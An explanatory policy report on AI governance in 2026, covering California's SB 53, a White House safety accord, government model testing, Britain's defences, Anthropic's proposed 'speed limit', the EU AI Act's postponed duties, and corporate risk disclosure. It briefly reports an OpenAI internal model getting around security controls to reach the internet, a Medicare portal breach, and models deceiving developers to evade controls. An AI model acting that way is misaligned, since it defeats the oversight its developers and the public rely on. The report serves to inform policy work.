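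California adopted SB 53 a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and it has applied since January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that these reports are not public. The EU also requires developers of its highest-risk general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office.

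California's definition of an incident is narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal injured nobody, so it would probably not have counted. A law like this could exclude the near misses that regulators would learn the most from.

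Other information depends on the companies' goodwill. In October, Anthropic agreed to give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. On September 29, the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on what President Trump now calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection.

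1. Controls inside the company monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them too.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The design is sensible, and much of it resembles what banks already do. But the reports go to the board, which may be slow to act on them if it is under commercial pressure. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

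### Testing by governments

Governments can check companies' claims only if they have people who can test the models. In the United States, that is mainly the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions helps show what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had favoured fast innovation without guardrails.

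In June, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. They finished it by the August 1 deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and briefed the largest companies at the White House a few days later, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. A company that was not at the meeting would have to decide whether to join the scheme without knowing its terms.

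Five weeks later, advocacy groups were still asking the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn what to look for. The case for keeping the rules for taking part secret seems weaker.

A bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 3952, would support the development of metrics and evaluation tools for AI. That might improve the tests, but a company would not have to hand over a model just because the tests were better.

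### Britain's defences

The British measures of October 12, 2026 come closest to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The measures, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), are at very different stages.

| Measure | Stage |
|---|---|
| AI that looks for flaws in government systems | Two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws, and the government is extending them |
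| Tests of the latest models by the AI Security Institute | Under way |
| A plan for responding to serious incidents involving AI agents | Officials have started work on it |
| Stronger protection for hospitals and utilities through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The government will "explore" it |
| Reporting of near misses | The government will look at how this could work |
| Support for ways of checking companies' claims about their models | Details to follow |

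The repairs to government systems are useful even if the worst fears about AI are wrong. However, the figure of 1,000 is weak evidence of how much harm the repairs prevented, because most of the flaws may have been minor, or a single one may have been serious enough to let an attacker shut down a benefits system.

The agent plan may matter more and is harder to judge. The government expects a major agent incident to spread faster and more widely than the emergencies it normally handles. A plan written for a slower emergency could fail much as the flu strategy did. The obvious precaution is to rehearse the agent plan and act on the results.

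### Powers to slow or stop development

The most far-reaching American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a less drastic law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess each advanced model when it starts to train the model or use it internally, as well as before release.
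- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would look for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government could block a training run as well as a release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a better one.
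- **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would block models that reached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, thinks the testing and pacing rules together come close to requiring a licence to train models. An agency could stop a company from training a model even if no disaster were imminent. That would be an early restriction, and an unusual one for the head of an AI company to request.

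Anthropic has adopted a milder speed limit on its own, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research meant to improve future ones. If a company trained such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would take up 12% of the time between models, and a 60- to 90-day wait would take up 50% to 75%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

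Anthropic's other steps required more sacrifice. It delayed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks, to January, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The main reason to want a law is that the company can reverse any of these decisions at any time.

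Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Parekh notes that they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

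Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law replaces state ones. Amodei wants the federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points but considers even the best current safety practice "woefully inadequate". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some are preparing a broad AI bill, though it would still need the president's signature.

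### The EU's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act is probably the best test so far of writing AI rules early. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk but missed general-purpose models, which soon became the most prominent kind of AI. National governments and the European Parliament later added a chapter on them, according to European Parliament Research.

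The duties for high-risk systems are the most relevant to moderately capable AI. They apply to uses such as hiring, policing, critical infrastructure and decisions about public benefits. A supplier must manage risks, check its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties would almost certainly apply to the benefits agency's approval system.

Those duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. That summer the EU postponed them.

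| Kind of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

European Parliament Research reports that the official reason for the delay was that the standards and support that companies needed to comply were not ready. If a law requires a system to be accurate, for instance, a supplier still needs to know how to measure accuracy and how much is enough. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Businesses had worried about the gap, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* says legislators gave the delay the highest priority because the old date was so close.

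In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) objects that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the duties demand too much and that the delay leaves them largely unchanged. Someone who thinks the duties are reasonable could also object, because people assessed using these systems must wait at least 16 months longer for the protection. The delay also penalised companies that had spent money to meet the original deadline, which may make companies slower to prepare for the next one.

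Passing a law was only part of the preparation, and the technical work behind it took longer than legislators had allowed. This doesn't show that the duties were a mistake, but legislators might have done better to start with duties that need no standards, such as telling people when software has made a decision about them.

Lawmakers can move faster when they respond to visible harm. According to European Parliament Research, Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps on June 16, in the same package as the delay. That was less than six months after users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs.

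Early definitions can also leave gaps. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, has a broader definition that includes systems that perform tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", whether or not they learn from data. That might cover a scheme like Robodebt, but the draft has no legal force.

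### What the largest companies disclose

Under laws about advanced models, most organisations that use AI are left to prepare on their own. In the United States, 33% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI in January 2026, and 42% did in August. Saeri and colleagues tried to find out how many of the world's largest companies publicly recognise the risks of AI.

Saeri and colleagues studied the 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched each company's website, reviewed nearly 14,000 results with the help of a language model, and kept 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. The model then marked passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked the classifications. To estimate the figure for all 1,000 companies, they counted each randomly chosen company nine times, because it represented nine of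 the 900 companies in that range.

Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the top 1,000 was 62%, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

| Risk | Share of the top 100 that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Systems that perform unreliably | 18% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Systems acting against human goals | 2% |
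| Failures among interacting AI systems | 1% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

Companies rarely mentioned the risks that matter most for moderately capable systems. Fewer than one in five acknowledged unreliability, and only one company acknowledged failures among interacting systems. Companies gave no more attention to the risks that experts in the earlier Delphi survey considered most severe than to other risks. Those in more vulnerable sectors acknowledged more risks, but where experts judged a sector "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, companies in that sector still failed to mention it 77% of the time.

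The study measures disclosure and can't show how well prepared companies are, because a company can manage a risk without writing about it. It also leaves out companies that were not publicly listed when the sample was drawn up, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Saeri and colleagues emailed the 178 companies for which they had contact details, asking for corrections or missing documents. The emails reached 173, and 16 replied.

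Of the top 100 companies, 71 described a precaution and 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described precautions without acknowledging any risk. Most of the others didn't connect their precautions to the risks they acknowledged, so outsiders can't tell whether the precautions fit the risks.

Saeri and colleagues propose that every large company report on a few common risks, plus those specific to its sector and its role in AI. There is some evidence that reporting rules change behaviour. When Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. AI risks are harder to measure than emissions, so a company might improve little except the wording of its reports.

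### What both sides of the argument agree on

In July 2025, some of the people who disagree most about AI's future met at a workshop, looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement with Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The 11-point statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk that November.

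Much of it depends on what they call strong AGI, meaning systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. The first five points are forecasts.

1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology. Industries will hand over tasks gradually, and people will mostly be able to switch to other work.
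2. If someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be a normal technology.
3. AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.
4. AI may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before that year.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

Events have supported the third forecast, and Epoch's tests of real work are consistent with the fourth. But the statement also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction already looked too cautious by late 2026, after models had proved famous theorems.

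The other six points concern policy. Some existing measures go part of the way towards them.

| What both sides want | Closest measure by December 2026 | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| More alignment research, and treating every AI system as possibly misaligned | Internal controls under the White House accord | A promise by six companies |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | EU duties on human oversight | Law, but postponed, and they require oversight without banning automation |
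| Transparency, independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | SB 53 and the accord | Transparency and whistleblower protection are law in California; audits are voluntary; outside researchers still lack a general legal protection |
| Government expertise on AI | CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute | Both test models, largely with companies' cooperation |
| AI spreading through the economy, including to defenders | Britain's search for software flaws | Under way |
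| No secret burst of rapid improvement | Anthropic's announcement that it had met its research threshold | Voluntary; Amodei's risk assessments for internal models would go further |

The second policy point is the most relevant to systems now in use. The statement's examples of what AI should not control include nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making. The United States, France and Britain have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but no comparable pledge covers the other examples. A benefits agency that lets a model refuse claims on its own would arguably breach the principle, but in most places it would not break any AI-specific law.

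The two sides still disagree about what comes later. In late 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They think strong AGI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit how fast anyone could build it. For the same reason, they expect self-improving AI to run into bottlenecks, while the AI Futures Project expects an explosion of new abilities.

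Narayanan and Kapoor think high benchmark scores are weak evidence that AI can take over the underlying work. The AI Futures Project accepts that there is a gap between scores and real work, but considers some benchmarks, especially those based on AI research tasks, important evidence of how close automation is.

Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with the AI Futures Project about control has the largest consequences for policy. Both sides want safeguards that work even if a system is misaligned, such as limits on what it can access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these to remain useful as AI improves, but the AI Futures Project expects them to fail against systems much more capable than people, so it considers solving alignment essential before anyone builds strong AGI. It also thinks people might sensibly hand important decisions to AI once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are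 safe, but says nobody is close to being able to show that.
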